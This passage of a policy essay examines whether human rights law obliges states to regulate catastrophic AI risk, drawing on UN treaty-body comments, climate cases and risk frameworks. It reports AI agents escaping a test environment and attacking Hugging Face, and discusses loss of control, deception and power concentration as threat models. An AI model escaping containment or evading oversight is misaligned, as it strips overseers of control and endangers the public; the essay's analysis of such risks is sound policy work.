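They could have found stronger support in the work of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant's sister treaty. In its 2020 general comment on science, the committee applied the precautionary principle to scientific research and its uses, and counted threats to human life and serious, irreversible damage as unacceptable harm. It added that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress. The comment covers technology directly, so the argument would not depend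 on extending a passage about pollution. China has joined the sister treaty but the United States has not, so a lawyer would need a different text for each country.

### Whether a threat is foreseeable when experts disagree

Precaution may matter less than the paper suggests, because an event can be foreseeable without being likely. A riverside town can foresee a flood that comes once in 200 years. The UN Human Rights Committee did not set a minimum probability for the disasters for which states should prepare. Its 2018 list included massive cyberattacks, although no cyberattack had killed people on a large scale by then.

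Suppose again that experts' estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, now for the chance that AI will kill most of humanity this century. Even the lower figure amounts to about 1 in 100,000 a year. That is about the same as the nuclear industry's usual safety target for severe core damage in a new reactor, and governments regulate reactors heavily even though a meltdown would kill vastly fewer people. A government that accepts the lower figure could therefore still have a duty to regulate AI.

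This argument does not work against someone who thinks the probability is practically zero, or that any estimate of it would be invented. Both positions are defensible for extinction, but they are harder to defend for a model that has helped untrained volunteers with dangerous biology in a test, because the government then has a test result to consider. A case depends less on precaution when it is closer to a capability that has been observed.

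Courts have also used different tests for foreseeability. When police fail to stop a murder, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. Almost no AI catastrophe would meet that test in advance. For dangerous industrial activities, the Court has required states to regulate the activity itself. Druzin and colleagues rely on those cases because they do not require an identified victim, but understate how much the judges knew when they ruled. In the leading case, about a rubbish tip in Istanbul, a methane explosion killed 39 people in 1993, two years after experts warned the authorities of the danger.

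### Teitiota and the problem of imminence

Complaining before a disaster is much harder than complaining after one, because only victims of a violation can complain to the Human Rights Committee. They can also complain only about countries that have joined a separate treaty, the Optional Protocol. Neither the United States nor China has joined, so nobody can use this procedure against the two countries that matter most. A case against another country could still influence how everyone reads Article 6.

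The first important climate case concerned Ioane Teitiota, whom New Zealand deported to Kiribati in 2015. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020), he said that rising seas had contaminated fresh water in Kiribati and caused violent disputes over land. A New Zealand tribunal had believed his account but found that the danger to his life remained "firmly in the realm of conjecture or surmise".

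The Committee agreed to consider his complaint but held that New Zealand's decision was not clearly arbitrary or unjust, according to InforMEA, a UN-backed database of environmental law. The Committee found that Kiribati might become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, which left time for its government and other countries to protect the population. It also accepted that conditions could violate the right to life before the sea covered the country. One dissenting member, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, objected that waiting for large numbers of deaths would defeat the purpose of protecting life.

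In Teitiota v. New Zealand, the Human Rights Committee let a man complain about a danger that had not yet killed him, which helps AI campaigners. But the case was about his deportation, so the Committee reviewed whether New Zealand had properly assessed his individual situation. It did not consider whether New Zealand was doing enough to prevent climate change.

The New Zealand tribunal compared his claim with an earlier complaint by more than 2,000 Dutch citizens, who said their country's position on nuclear weapons endangered their lives. The Committee refused to consider that complaint in 2006 because the complainants faced no imminent violation. The tribunal thought sea-level rise was, in a broad sense, more imminent than nuclear war because scientists could predict the climate better. AI catastrophe is more like nuclear war in this respect, because nobody can measure its approach the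 way they can measure rising seas.

Yet the same Committee had called for a ban on nuclear weapons in 1984. It evidently thought that a danger to everyone could be extremely serious without making any particular person a victim, and that view makes it harder to bring a case about extinction.

### The Torres Strait case

The Committee's later decision against Australia dealt more directly with prevention. In May 2019, eight Indigenous residents of low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had failed to cut its emissions or protect the islands. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023) records damage that had already happened, including annual floods in one village and a tidal surge that scattered human remains from family graves.

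Australia replied that the islanders faced no current or imminent threat, and that nobody could trace the effects of climate change to one country's policies. It quoted OHCHR's statement that it was "virtually impossible" to disentangle the causes linking one country's emissions to a particular effect. A government accused of failing to regulate an AI developer would surely make both arguments.

The Committee ruled in the islanders' favour, but not on the right to life. According to *Billy et al v Australia (3624/2019) Views of 21 July 2022*, from Australia's Attorney-General's Department, it found violations of Article 17, which protects private and family life, and Article 27, which protects the culture of minorities. Gavouneli notes in *Introductory Note to Views Adopted by the Committee Under Art. 5(4)* that the Committee had never before found a country in breach of the Covenant over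 climate measures.

According to the legal site Völkerrechtsblog, the majority saw no "real and reasonably foreseeable risk" to the islanders' lives under Article 6. The islands might become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but that left time for protective measures, and Australia was already taking some. Several members disagreed. Three of them argued in a joint opinion that the majority had taken too strict a test from Teitiota, a deportation case.

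Druzin and colleagues cite the Torres Strait case to show that a threat need not be imminent. The case partly supports them, because the Committee did consider harm many years away. But they do not mention that the Committee found no violation of the right to life, which is a serious omission in an article that relies on that right.

The majority's reasoning could still support a claim about AI, because it depended on the government having time to act and already taking measures such as building sea walls. A country with a dangerous developer and no safety rules could not show that it was taking comparable measures. If a system escaped control suddenly, the country might also not have 10 years to adapt.

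### Complaints that do not need a victim

There are two ways to raise the issue without a victim. The first is the Committee's regular review of each country that has joined the Covenant. The members could ask the American government what it does to stop AI companies from endangering life, then publish recommendations. But they last reviewed the United States in October 2023, and the normal cycle is eight years.

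The other is the unused procedure for complaints between states. The United States accepted it in 1992, so another country that has also accepted it, such as Germany, could complain that the United States was failing to protect life from its AI developers. Germany would not have to show that any German was a victim. But if the two governments could not settle the matter, the Committee would report only the facts and each side's arguments, without ruling on who was right. Germany would also risk a quarrel with an ally.

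### People abroad

Most of the people whom an American or Chinese AI model could kill live in other countries. The UN Human Rights Committee says states must ensure that activities on their territory, including those of companies based there, are consistent with the right to life if they have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on people outside that territory. On this view, a government cannot ignore an AI developer just because the likely victims are foreigners.

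The word "direct" is hard to apply. If a company's own system escaped and shut down a hospital abroad, the connection would be fairly clear. If a terrorist downloaded a model in one country and released a virus in another, the government would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, and the company might reply that it had published the model for scientists. The government's argument would be weaker if it had seen test results beforehand showing what the model could do.

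Courts disagree on how far such duties extend. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for serious cross-border damage from activities under their control. They do not discuss a contrary decision from 2024, when the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over climate change. The judges feared that allowing the claim would give states duties towards people almost anywhere in the world. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant protects only people within its own territory.

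### What the International Court of Justice added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice offered a way around some of these problems. In a unanimous advisory opinion on climate change, the court held that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be breaking international law. The opinion isn't binding, but customary law applies to China and the United States whichever treaties they have joined.

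The judges also rejected the excuse that many countries contribute to the problem, holding that each state is responsible for its own conduct. AI companies and governments often use a similar excuse, that holding back is pointless because somebody else will build the same system. Druzin and colleagues themselves describe AI as an arms race that nobody can stop alone. After the 2025 opinion, a government could still say that its restraint would achieve little, but would have trouble claiming that this removes its duty.

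Blame might even be easier to assign for an AI catastrophe than for climate change. Investigators might trace an escaped system to one company and one decision, whereas carbon dioxide from billions of sources has mixed in the air over two centuries.

In other respects the analogy is poor. The Court could rely on decades of government-approved reports by the UN's climate scientists and judge a country's efforts against several climate treaties. For AI there is one preliminary report from the Scientific Panel and no global treaty on dangerous models. The customary duty also concerns harm to the environment, so a lawyer would have to argue that it covers harm to people from an engineered virus or an attack on a water system, perhaps by citing the Corfu Channel case about mines.

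Climate change has also harmed people already, so judges can compare forecasts with what has happened so far, which they could not do for human extinction. This is a good reason to build the first cases around incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, even though they are far less serious than the harms people fear most.

### Regulation or a halt

Druzin and colleagues say that states must keep assessing the risks of AI and create laws that effectively deter threats to life. They say these laws should cover the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, a list they take from a European case about mudslides in Russia. States would also have to cooperate, investigate deadly incidents and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues think developers who go ahead despite a grave risk should bear more responsibility if they cannot predict what their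 system will do.

They leave the details to others, and most of what they propose sounds like ordinary regulation. But they also write that states should not let AI products onto the market until their possible harms "are fully understood, including their potential existential threat". Like OHCHR's precautionary rule, this would block every frontier model if governments applied it literally, and it would miss systems that a company uses only internally. They do not seem to notice how far this requirement goes beyond a licensing system.

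Such a strict rule, which would put the burden of proof on developers, has weak legal support. Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

The paper also argues that no aim could justify AI development if it led to extinction. That is true, but a developer creates a risk of extinction, not the certainty of it. States allow power stations and vaccines, which also carry some risk of death, if the risk is small enough. The argument doesn't establish how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

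Halting AI development could also lead to deaths, for example by delaying new drugs. UNESCO has encouraged governments to use AI to improve health and contain disease outbreaks. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues against regulating AI for existential risk at present, on the grounds that such benefits are certain while the danger is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can calculate. But Sunstein also wants governments to choose the cheapest effective measures, which would rarely include a complete halt.

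The limit on disproportionate burdens in General Comment 36 leads to a similar result, although Druzin and colleagues do not discuss it. In the earlier example, the leading company in the official's country wants to release a model that helped untrained people grow a dangerous virus. Delaying that one model would cost the company some months of sales and might save a great many lives. If the company could not fix the problem, I think Article 6 would require the government to stop the release, or at least restrict who could use the model. The official could not find as strong an answer in any of the Council's resolutions.

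Halting all frontier training would be a much greater burden, and the benefit would be less certain if other countries carried on. The duty might still require a halt if no smaller measure would be enough and governments had strong evidence that the next generation of systems would escape control. Before then, the duty more plausibly requires governments to have inspectors, access to test results and the legal power to stop a developer, because without that power they couldn't fulfil the duty even if they foresaw the danger.

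### What treaty committees have done about AI

No treaty committee appears to have applied the right to life to a general-purpose AI model, though a recommendation about AI safety would be easy to miss among the many country reviews the committees publish every year. In 2025 Druzin and colleagues wrote that the human rights system had "yet to grapple" with AI as an existential risk. They also claimed that the bodies monitoring the right to life had begun to address AI, but their main example was a recommendation on ethics from UNESCO, which is not a treaty body.

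The statement in General Comment 36 that comes closest to a duty to prevent AI catastrophe is the one about autonomous weapons. Other committees have discussed AI in relation to racial profiling and children's use of digital technology, and the 2020 comment on science covers AI among other new technologies. None of these addresses a company losing control of its own AI system.

The UN Human Rights Committee could fill the gap without waiting for a complaint by issuing a general comment that explains what evidence about an AI model should lead a state to intervene. Its last comment on the right to life under Article 6, adopted in 2018, added cyberattacks. That comment took three years to write, however, and companies now replace their leading models every few months. A new comment would need to address capabilities, such as helping an untrained person make a pathogen, rather than specific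 models, so that it was not out of date when adopted.

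## Whether rights language clarified or diluted catastrophic risk

The table below answers the four questions for each of the main documents. Where the last column mentions only autonomous weapons, the document sets no limit for other kinds of AI.

| Document | Catastrophic hazards named | Mechanism and likelihood | Who must act | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Comment 36 (2018) | Weapons of mass destruction, massive cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | Foreseeable threats, with no minimum probability | States | Do not develop autonomous weapons unless their use clearly complies with Article 6 |
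| UN B-Tech Project, taxonomy (2023) | None directly, though disinformation may cause widespread violence | Mechanisms for some harms, no likelihoods | Companies and states | No rule |
| UN Human Rights Council, resolutions 53/29 and 59/11 (2023, 2025) | None in 2023, and no delegation raised one in the 2025 debate | Effects "not fully understood" | States and companies | Refrain from uses that cannot comply with human rights law (2025) |
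| General Assembly, resolution 78/265 (2024) | Accidents and malicious actors, in general terms | None | States and other users | Cease uses that pose "undue risks" to rights |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, final report (2024) | Mass-casualty weapons, terrorism, loss of control | A survey of concern, no probabilities | Mostly states | No automated decisions to kill |
| OHCHR, report on due diligence (2026) | No clear example, but concern about interacting AI agents | Errors that spread across a population, no probabilities | States and companies | Do not deploy in sensitive areas if the state cannot assess or mitigate the risk |
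| Scientific Panel, preliminary findings (2026) | Misuse and loss of control | Evidence from tests, no probability of catastrophe | Outside its mandate | Outside its mandate |
| High Commissioner's speech (September 2026) | Existential risk, escape from tests | No route to extinction, no likelihood | Host countries, supply-chain countries, companies | Unspecified red lines |
| High Commissioner's letter (September 2026) | Collapse of essential services, weapons of mass destruction | Failing agents, no likelihood | States and companies | Limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe |

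None of the documents gives a probability for a catastrophe. Nearly all of them identify somebody who should act, largely because human rights law already assigns duties to states and responsibilities to companies. The hazards they cover changed most over time. Most documents from before 2026 omit loss of control or deal with it briefly, while the Scientific Panel and High Commissioner Türk later gave it a prominent place. The Panel relied on technical evidence and Türk on industry insiders, rather than on a closer reading of human rights treaties.

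We also need some idea of what governments would have written without rights language to decide whether it diluted the danger. The Bletchley Declaration is a fair comparison because governments signed it in the month B-Tech published its taxonomy and wrote it mainly about safety. Safety language helped them describe the hazard more clearly, and they warned of both catastrophic harm and problems controlling advanced models. But they committed themselves to little more than research, cooperation and further meetings, and they did not specify when a company should hold back a model.

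### The case for clarification

The argument for rights language rests on four premises:

1. Governments have already agreed on human rights, so nobody has to negotiate new norms first.
2. Rights come with duty-bearers, so a warning about rights is addressed to somebody.
3. Rights direct attention to the people who would suffer.
4. Anyone who suffers a violation is entitled to a remedy, which gives governments and companies a reason to be careful.

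B-Tech also says that rights give engineers, officials and campaigners a shared language. But people who share that language can still draw opposite conclusions from it. The Council's resolution 53/29 lists the right to life among the rights at risk and also highlights everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. A government that wants to stop a company from publishing a powerful model's weights can cite the right to life, while a university that wants to download them can cite the right to science. Human rights lawyers approach such conflicts by asking whether a restriction is necessary and proportionate, but to answer that they still need virologists to assess how dangerous the model is.

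People from rival countries also share vocabularies other than rights. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as researchers in Britain and Germany. Zeng Yi, of a Beijing safety institute, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of Cambridge, co-led the report. It defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and possibly threatening to humanity's long-term survival, and lists loss of control, deception and self-replication among the main causes. Although the contributors were not speaking for their institutions or countries, the report suggests that Chinese and Western specialists can discuss dangerous capabilities without first settling their governments' disagreements about human rights.

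The second premise is stronger. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, applies it to severe risks in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). IHRB warns that accidents, malicious use or loss of control could cause large-scale harm, and holds both states and AI companies responsible for preventing it. It also separates three duties that official texts often treat as one. Transparency means giving people information, accountability means answering for harm and for breaking rules, and human oversight means being able to check a system while it operates. A company testing AI agents could publish all its results without having anyone watch the agents. To meet all three duties, it would have to disclose the results, answer to a regulator if the agents escaped, and have an engineer who could halt the test.

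However, identifying a duty-bearer does not make it comply. IHRB recognises this and asks what leverage governments would have if the major companies refused to take part. It proposes binding requirements on companies for risk disclosure before deployment, independent audits and red-teaming (attempts by specialists to make a system misbehave). These measures are sensible, but governments would have to legislate for them.

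There may also be too many duty-bearers. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a pathogen, the developer, the cloud provider and the regulator could each blame one of the others. The Advisory Body similarly worried that fewer and fewer individuals would have to answer for their decisions to automate. Rights law can hold several parties responsible at once, but investigators still have to find out what each party knew and could have prevented.

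On the third premise, IHRB argues that the people most exposed to AI risks often live in countries with the least capacity to govern them, and that excluded people know things about harm that others do not. Such knowledge could help limit the damage even in a pandemic. Nurses at a rural clinic may know that a blood sample takes three weeks to reach a laboratory, so an outbreak could spread for that long before anyone identified it. A health ministry could then put a laboratory nearer the clinic. But the nurses cannot tell whether a new model would help somebody make the virus, so the decision to release the model depends on other evidence.

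Remedy is the hardest premise to apply to catastrophes. IHRB points out that people harmed by AI often have no clear way to get redress, especially across borders. If they could sue, a developer might take more care before releasing a model. But that incentive stops growing once a disaster would bankrupt the company. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer might demand safety tests before covering a model. No insurer could pay for ten million deaths, though, so governments would still need rules that apply before release.

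### The case for dilution

Few people have argued in print that rights language weakens warnings about AI catastrophe. Britain raised nearly the reverse concern with the Council, that vague principles would dilute human rights law. In the 1960s, the philosopher Maurice Cranston similarly argued that including claims such as the right to paid holidays in the Universal Declaration made all human rights sound like aspirations. Critics of the UN's work on AI could fairly worry that the risk of a pandemic would also seem less urgent if it were listed among dozens of lesser harms.

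Another problem is that a future catastrophe has no identifiable victims. Human rights campaigners often start with a person, such as a prisoner or a woman whose face appears in a deepfake, and that person's story helps explain why the law should change. If officials choose their topics from the complaints that reach them, they will probably leave a future pandemic until last.

Human rights law depends less on victims than campaigning does. Governments set speed limits without knowing who would otherwise die, and under General Comment 36 a government can breach the right to life before anyone has died. Without a victim, it is harder to bring a complaint or attract publicity, but the government still has its duty. UN officials could therefore choose some of the subjects they examine from scientific assessments instead of waiting for complaints.

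Long lists of harms can also make unlike harms look equally important. The Council begins resolution 53/29 by recalling that human rights are universal, indivisible and interdependent. At a conference in Vienna in 1993, governments agreed to treat all human rights on the same footing and with the same emphasis. This is a good principle for judging governments, because it stops them from using good schools to excuse censorship. But it would be a bad way to rank AI hazards if it gave a confusing privacy notice the same priority as an engineered virus.

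But the principle applies to rights, and two violations of the same right can differ enormously in gravity. Under the severity test in the Guiding Principles, the virus would rank far above the privacy notice. The Covenant itself lets governments suspend parts of the right to assemble during a genuine national emergency, but never the right to life. UN human rights bodies therefore had legal grounds for putting mass deaths first, but mostly did not use them.

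Long lists of risks are also common outside human rights. The World Internet Conference puts catastrophic and existential risks last of five categories, after subjects such as crime and misinformation. But it also matches each kind of risk to a response. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, and sustained monitoring for harms that build up slowly. Where the damage may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Human rights officials could sort their own lists this way without leaving out any right.

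The next objection is that rights language provides neither probabilities nor thresholds. Researchers at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, offer a partial answer in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025). They choose tasks that may put rights at risk in a particular setting, devise measures of the scope, scale and likelihood of the harm, and use the results to judge the risk to each right. They tested this method on language models in political journalism.

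Suppose a newspaper has a model summarise 1,000 political stories and finds that 12 summaries falsely accuse someone of a crime. If it plans to publish 20,000 summaries a year, it can expect about 240 false accusations unless editors catch them. An engineer can thus test the model for risks to the right to a reputation, and the results give the newspaper a likelihood, an approximate number of victims and a reason to delay.

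The same method would work much less well for a pandemic. Testers can measure whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions, but they cannot run 1,000 terrorist plots to measure how often one causes an epidemic. The Berkeley researchers also stress that evaluators need to test a model in the setting where people will use it, and people use a general-purpose model in millions of settings. Technical specialists lack a probability too, and the World Internet Conference concedes that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. It would therefore be unfair to blame human rights officials for having no figure, but fairer to blame them for not asking for a threshold, since a company can set one without knowing the probability.

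The last difficulty is that remedies depend on survivors. A court can order compensation for a wrongful arrest, but nobody could bring a claim after human extinction. Even a disaster that left many survivors might destroy the courts, the records and the company that was supposed to pay.

However, international law includes remedies meant to prevent future harm. A state that breaches its obligations must stop and, where circumstances require it, guarantee that it will not repeat the breach. If a government had negligently allowed AI agents to escape from a test, it might meet that obligation by forbidding the developer to repeat the test without better containment. This remedy could apply even if the escape had killed nobody, but only if people noticed a breach or near miss. It therefore offers no protection against a first serious failure that is too severe to recover from.

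### Whether extinction draws attention away from present abuses

Some people make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracts from abuses already taking place. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described narratives about existential risk as fearmongering and urged people to discuss actual risks. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article in which critics said believers in AI doom obsessed over one kind of catastrophe and ignored many others. The paper itself takes the other side, arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

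The complaint that attention to catastrophic risk distracts from present harms can be about individuals or institutions. On institutions, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for AI governance can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. For example, an official who cares about discrimination might have no time to work on it because her minister wants a paper on superintelligence. Researchers cannot detect this kind of distraction by surveying the public, but they can use surveys to test whether individuals lose interest in present harms when they read about extinction.

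*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the survey company Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

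Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect participants' answers. Each treatment group read five of these headlines, with a short introduction to each story. One group read only about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about the benefits of AI, while a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

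| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | — | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | — | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating, with adjusted P-values in brackets. A P-value is the probability of finding an effect at least that large by chance if the headlines made no difference. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all of them were false.

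The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In Study 1, concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose. The main evidence of distraction is a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with a larger sample in Study 3 and found a small, insignificant rise. This is good evidence against a large and general distraction effect, though a small one might have gone undetected.

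Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is surprising if they were thinking of human extinction. Perhaps some of them found it hard to rate job losses and extinction on the same ten-point scale. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present problems.

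The experiments cannot show how diplomats behave. Participants could rate every danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas the Human Rights Council has limited staff, money and meeting time, so a study of extinction might mean one fewer study of surveillance. Diplomats also follow instructions from their capitals, and they hear about a subject for months or years instead of reading five headlines. All the participants lived in the United States or Britain, but most governments on the Council represent other countries.

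A better test for diplomats would be to compare the Council's agenda, budget and resolutions before and after it began to discuss extinction. Its AI resolution of October 2026 is weak evidence that extinction had not crowded out everything else, because countries had already submitted their proposals by the day Türk spoke and had little time to react to him.

The dilution argument also predicts that, conversely, reading about bias and lost jobs makes people worry less about catastrophe. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read such headlines, but their distraction hypothesis did not cover this effect, and their article does not estimate it. The most direct test would be to have people read about the same danger first in technical language and then in rights language, but the study did not do this.

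There is also a tactical argument for talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and do not see how the warnings relate to their own lives. It reports that concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and cites a test of messages on 1,063 respondents as support. On that view, Türk could win more support for regulating frontier AI by talking about children and work. But a public worried about jobs may demand a law about jobs, which need not require anyone to test a model for biological knowledge.

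### A division of labour between scientists and rights bodies

Another possibility is that scientists identify the hazards and human rights bodies decide what governments and companies owe people because of them. Few people seem to defend this position at length, but several organisations come close to it in practice. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* puts catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks under "peace and security", and lists surveillance, discrimination and disinformation separately, under the rule of law and human rights. Its signatories include the AI researcher Stuart Russell as well as Mary Robinson, so it was not the work of human rights specialists alone.

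The Elders do not explain the separation, and it could mislead readers into thinking that a biological attack is a matter for armies and intelligence agencies, with no bearing on the right to life. A real division of labour would apply both kinds of expertise to the same hazard, with virologists determining what a model can do and lawyers determining what the government has to do about it.

Scientists already have a well-developed way of sorting hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, groups them by how they arise: malicious use (including cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control), and systemic risks (including effects on labour markets and human autonomy). Here "systemic" refers to the effects of a whole society adopting AI, which is closer to what human rights officials mean by the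 word than to what engineers mean. The next table shows where three events would probably fall under four classification schemes.

| Scheme | A model helps make a pathogen | Agents escape human control | Deepfakes mislead voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | Malfunctions | Malicious use |
| World Internet Conference | Misuse, or catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Information integrity |
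| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Individuals' physical integrity | No clear entry | Politics and society |
| UN B-Tech Project | No entry | No entry | Taking part in public affairs |

The scientific categories are more useful for prevention. A developer can respond to "malicious use" by restricting who may use the model and to "malfunctions" by changing how it trains and contains the model. Knowing that both threaten physical integrity would not help the developer choose between these responses. The rights categories add more for deepfakes, because they identify both the voter's right to take part in elections and the speaker's right to make satire, which a regulator has to respect.

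Companies' own frameworks go further than any of these lists by setting thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set a "High" threshold for biology, which a model would cross if it could meaningfully help people with only basic technical training to make a known biological threat. OpenAI committed not to release such a model without sufficient safeguards, and to halt further development at a higher threshold, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. Companies revise these documents often, but this version specified a danger and a consequence more exactly than any of the UN documents did.

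OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This exception would apply just when the public most needed protection, though it is understandable for a business, whose own restraint might achieve little. Human rights law could help here, because one government's duty to protect life does not lapse when another government neglects its own. A state could write a company's technical threshold into law without the exception.

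A legislature or regulator would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable, set a number, and defend it in public. Suppose 10 of 100 untrained volunteers manage to grow a harmless virus using an ordinary search engine, and 30 of another 100 manage it with the model's help. Scientists can report that the model tripled the success rate and how uncertain that figure is, but they can't determine from the experiment whether a tripling is too much. The right to life doesn't settle the question either, because it requires protection without specifying a percentage.

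Scientists would also need to agree on enough of the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work arguing that AI could soon disempower humanity and other work that treats existential risk as hype. Complete agreement is unlikely, but a result like the one from the volunteers may be enough to delay a model's release.

### Agents that escape without hurting anyone

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of rights language, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment but apparently hurt nobody. B-Tech's method starts with the people who are left worse off. Hugging Face is a company, so it has no rights under the Covenant. Assessors could ask whether the agents had seen its users' private data. If the agents had not, they might record a property offence that affected few people and caused damage engineers could repair. On severity, the incident would then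 rank below many ordinary cases of discrimination.

Engineers would pay more attention to which barriers the agents had overcome and whether anyone could have stopped them. By those criteria, the incident was serious even if it caused no damage, because the next group of agents might reach a hospital. There were signs of this worry in the Advisory Body's 2024 survey, in which one in six of the experts who were very concerned about unintended harm expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects.

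Technical definitions can miss the same thing. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption to infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. If agents escaped but caused no harm, the event might not count. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by collecting reports of near collisions. Few countries seem ready to do the same for AI. Of the 24 that the Conference examined, fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

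Human rights due diligence covers potential harm, so a careful assessor would ask what the agents could have done elsewhere. The answer would move the incident up the ranking, but only an engineer could give it. IHRB's proposals combine the two approaches fairly well because they include mandatory incident disclosure and independent verification. A regulator could use computer security's definition of an escape and cite the right to life in requiring the company to report it, since people's lives may depend on finding out how it happened.

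Türk handled the escape better than he would have under his office's earlier method, because he treated it as a warning without waiting to find someone who had been injured. But if the test environment was at fault, limiting the model's power, as he suggested, might leave the same flaw in place for the next model.

### A slow concentration of power

Rights language has an advantage when the risk is concentrated power. Suppose a government buys AI for more and more of its work, always from one supplier whose owner is close to the president. In the second year, the ministries replace half their clerks. In the fourth, the police use the system to decide which protests to ban. By the seventh, court cases against senior officials always seem to be heard last. In the tenth, the president orders the system to remove opposition supporters from the electoral roll, and hardly any officials remain who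 could refuse. If no later election can undo this, it could be an existential catastrophe without anyone being killed, because a permanent dictatorship could destroy humanity's prospects if it spread worldwide.

The supplier's model might never cross a capability threshold. It could sort a list of voters without knowing any biology or escaping human control, and the software may do exactly what the government ordered. Tests for dangerous capabilities would therefore not detect the problem. A human rights monitor would have something to report by the fourth year, because the Covenant protects peaceful assembly, and again when the courts stopped treating people equally. That would be several years before the last election.

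In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) promised to use human rights as an early warning tool for armed conflict, and the same idea would suit this case. His office and the treaty committees have decades of experience with governments that ban protests and interfere with courts, and few AI laboratories have anyone who could recognise that pattern. Türk also said, about the economy rather than AI, that the concentration of wealth and power in "one small corner of humanity" was undermining stability.

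Still, the monitor would probably have missed the second year. Replacing the clerks might not violate anyone's rights, since nobody has a human right to have a clerk process their tax return. The replacement mattered because officials who can refuse an unlawful order are a check on a president, and automation removed many of them. Rights violations appeared only when the government began to use the power it had already gained.

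Companies can also accumulate power without violating anyone's rights. IHRB warns that a few firms control computing capacity, data and foundation models, and links this concentration to competition, dependence and national sovereignty. The Advisory Body said it wanted to make more likely a future in which many organisations use smaller models that work together, rather than one in which fewer and fewer companies build ever larger models. Neither organisation said how much concentration would be too much.

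Competition law has a measure of market concentration, although it was designed for a different purpose. American regulators square each company's percentage share of a market, add the results, and call the market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Türk's figure is that five companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If each had 14 per cent and many small firms shared the rest, the total would be about 980. The real shares are surely less equal, which would raise the total, but the example shows that five executives could control most of a vital resource in a market that regulators would not call highly concentrated.

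A more useful threshold for governments might be the number of people who could refuse an order. A law could forbid any agency to automate arrests, court rulings or vote counting unless enough independent officials remained to check the system and overrule it. Human rights lawyers would be well placed to choose which powers need this protection, and engineers would have to test whether the officials' controls actually stopped the system.
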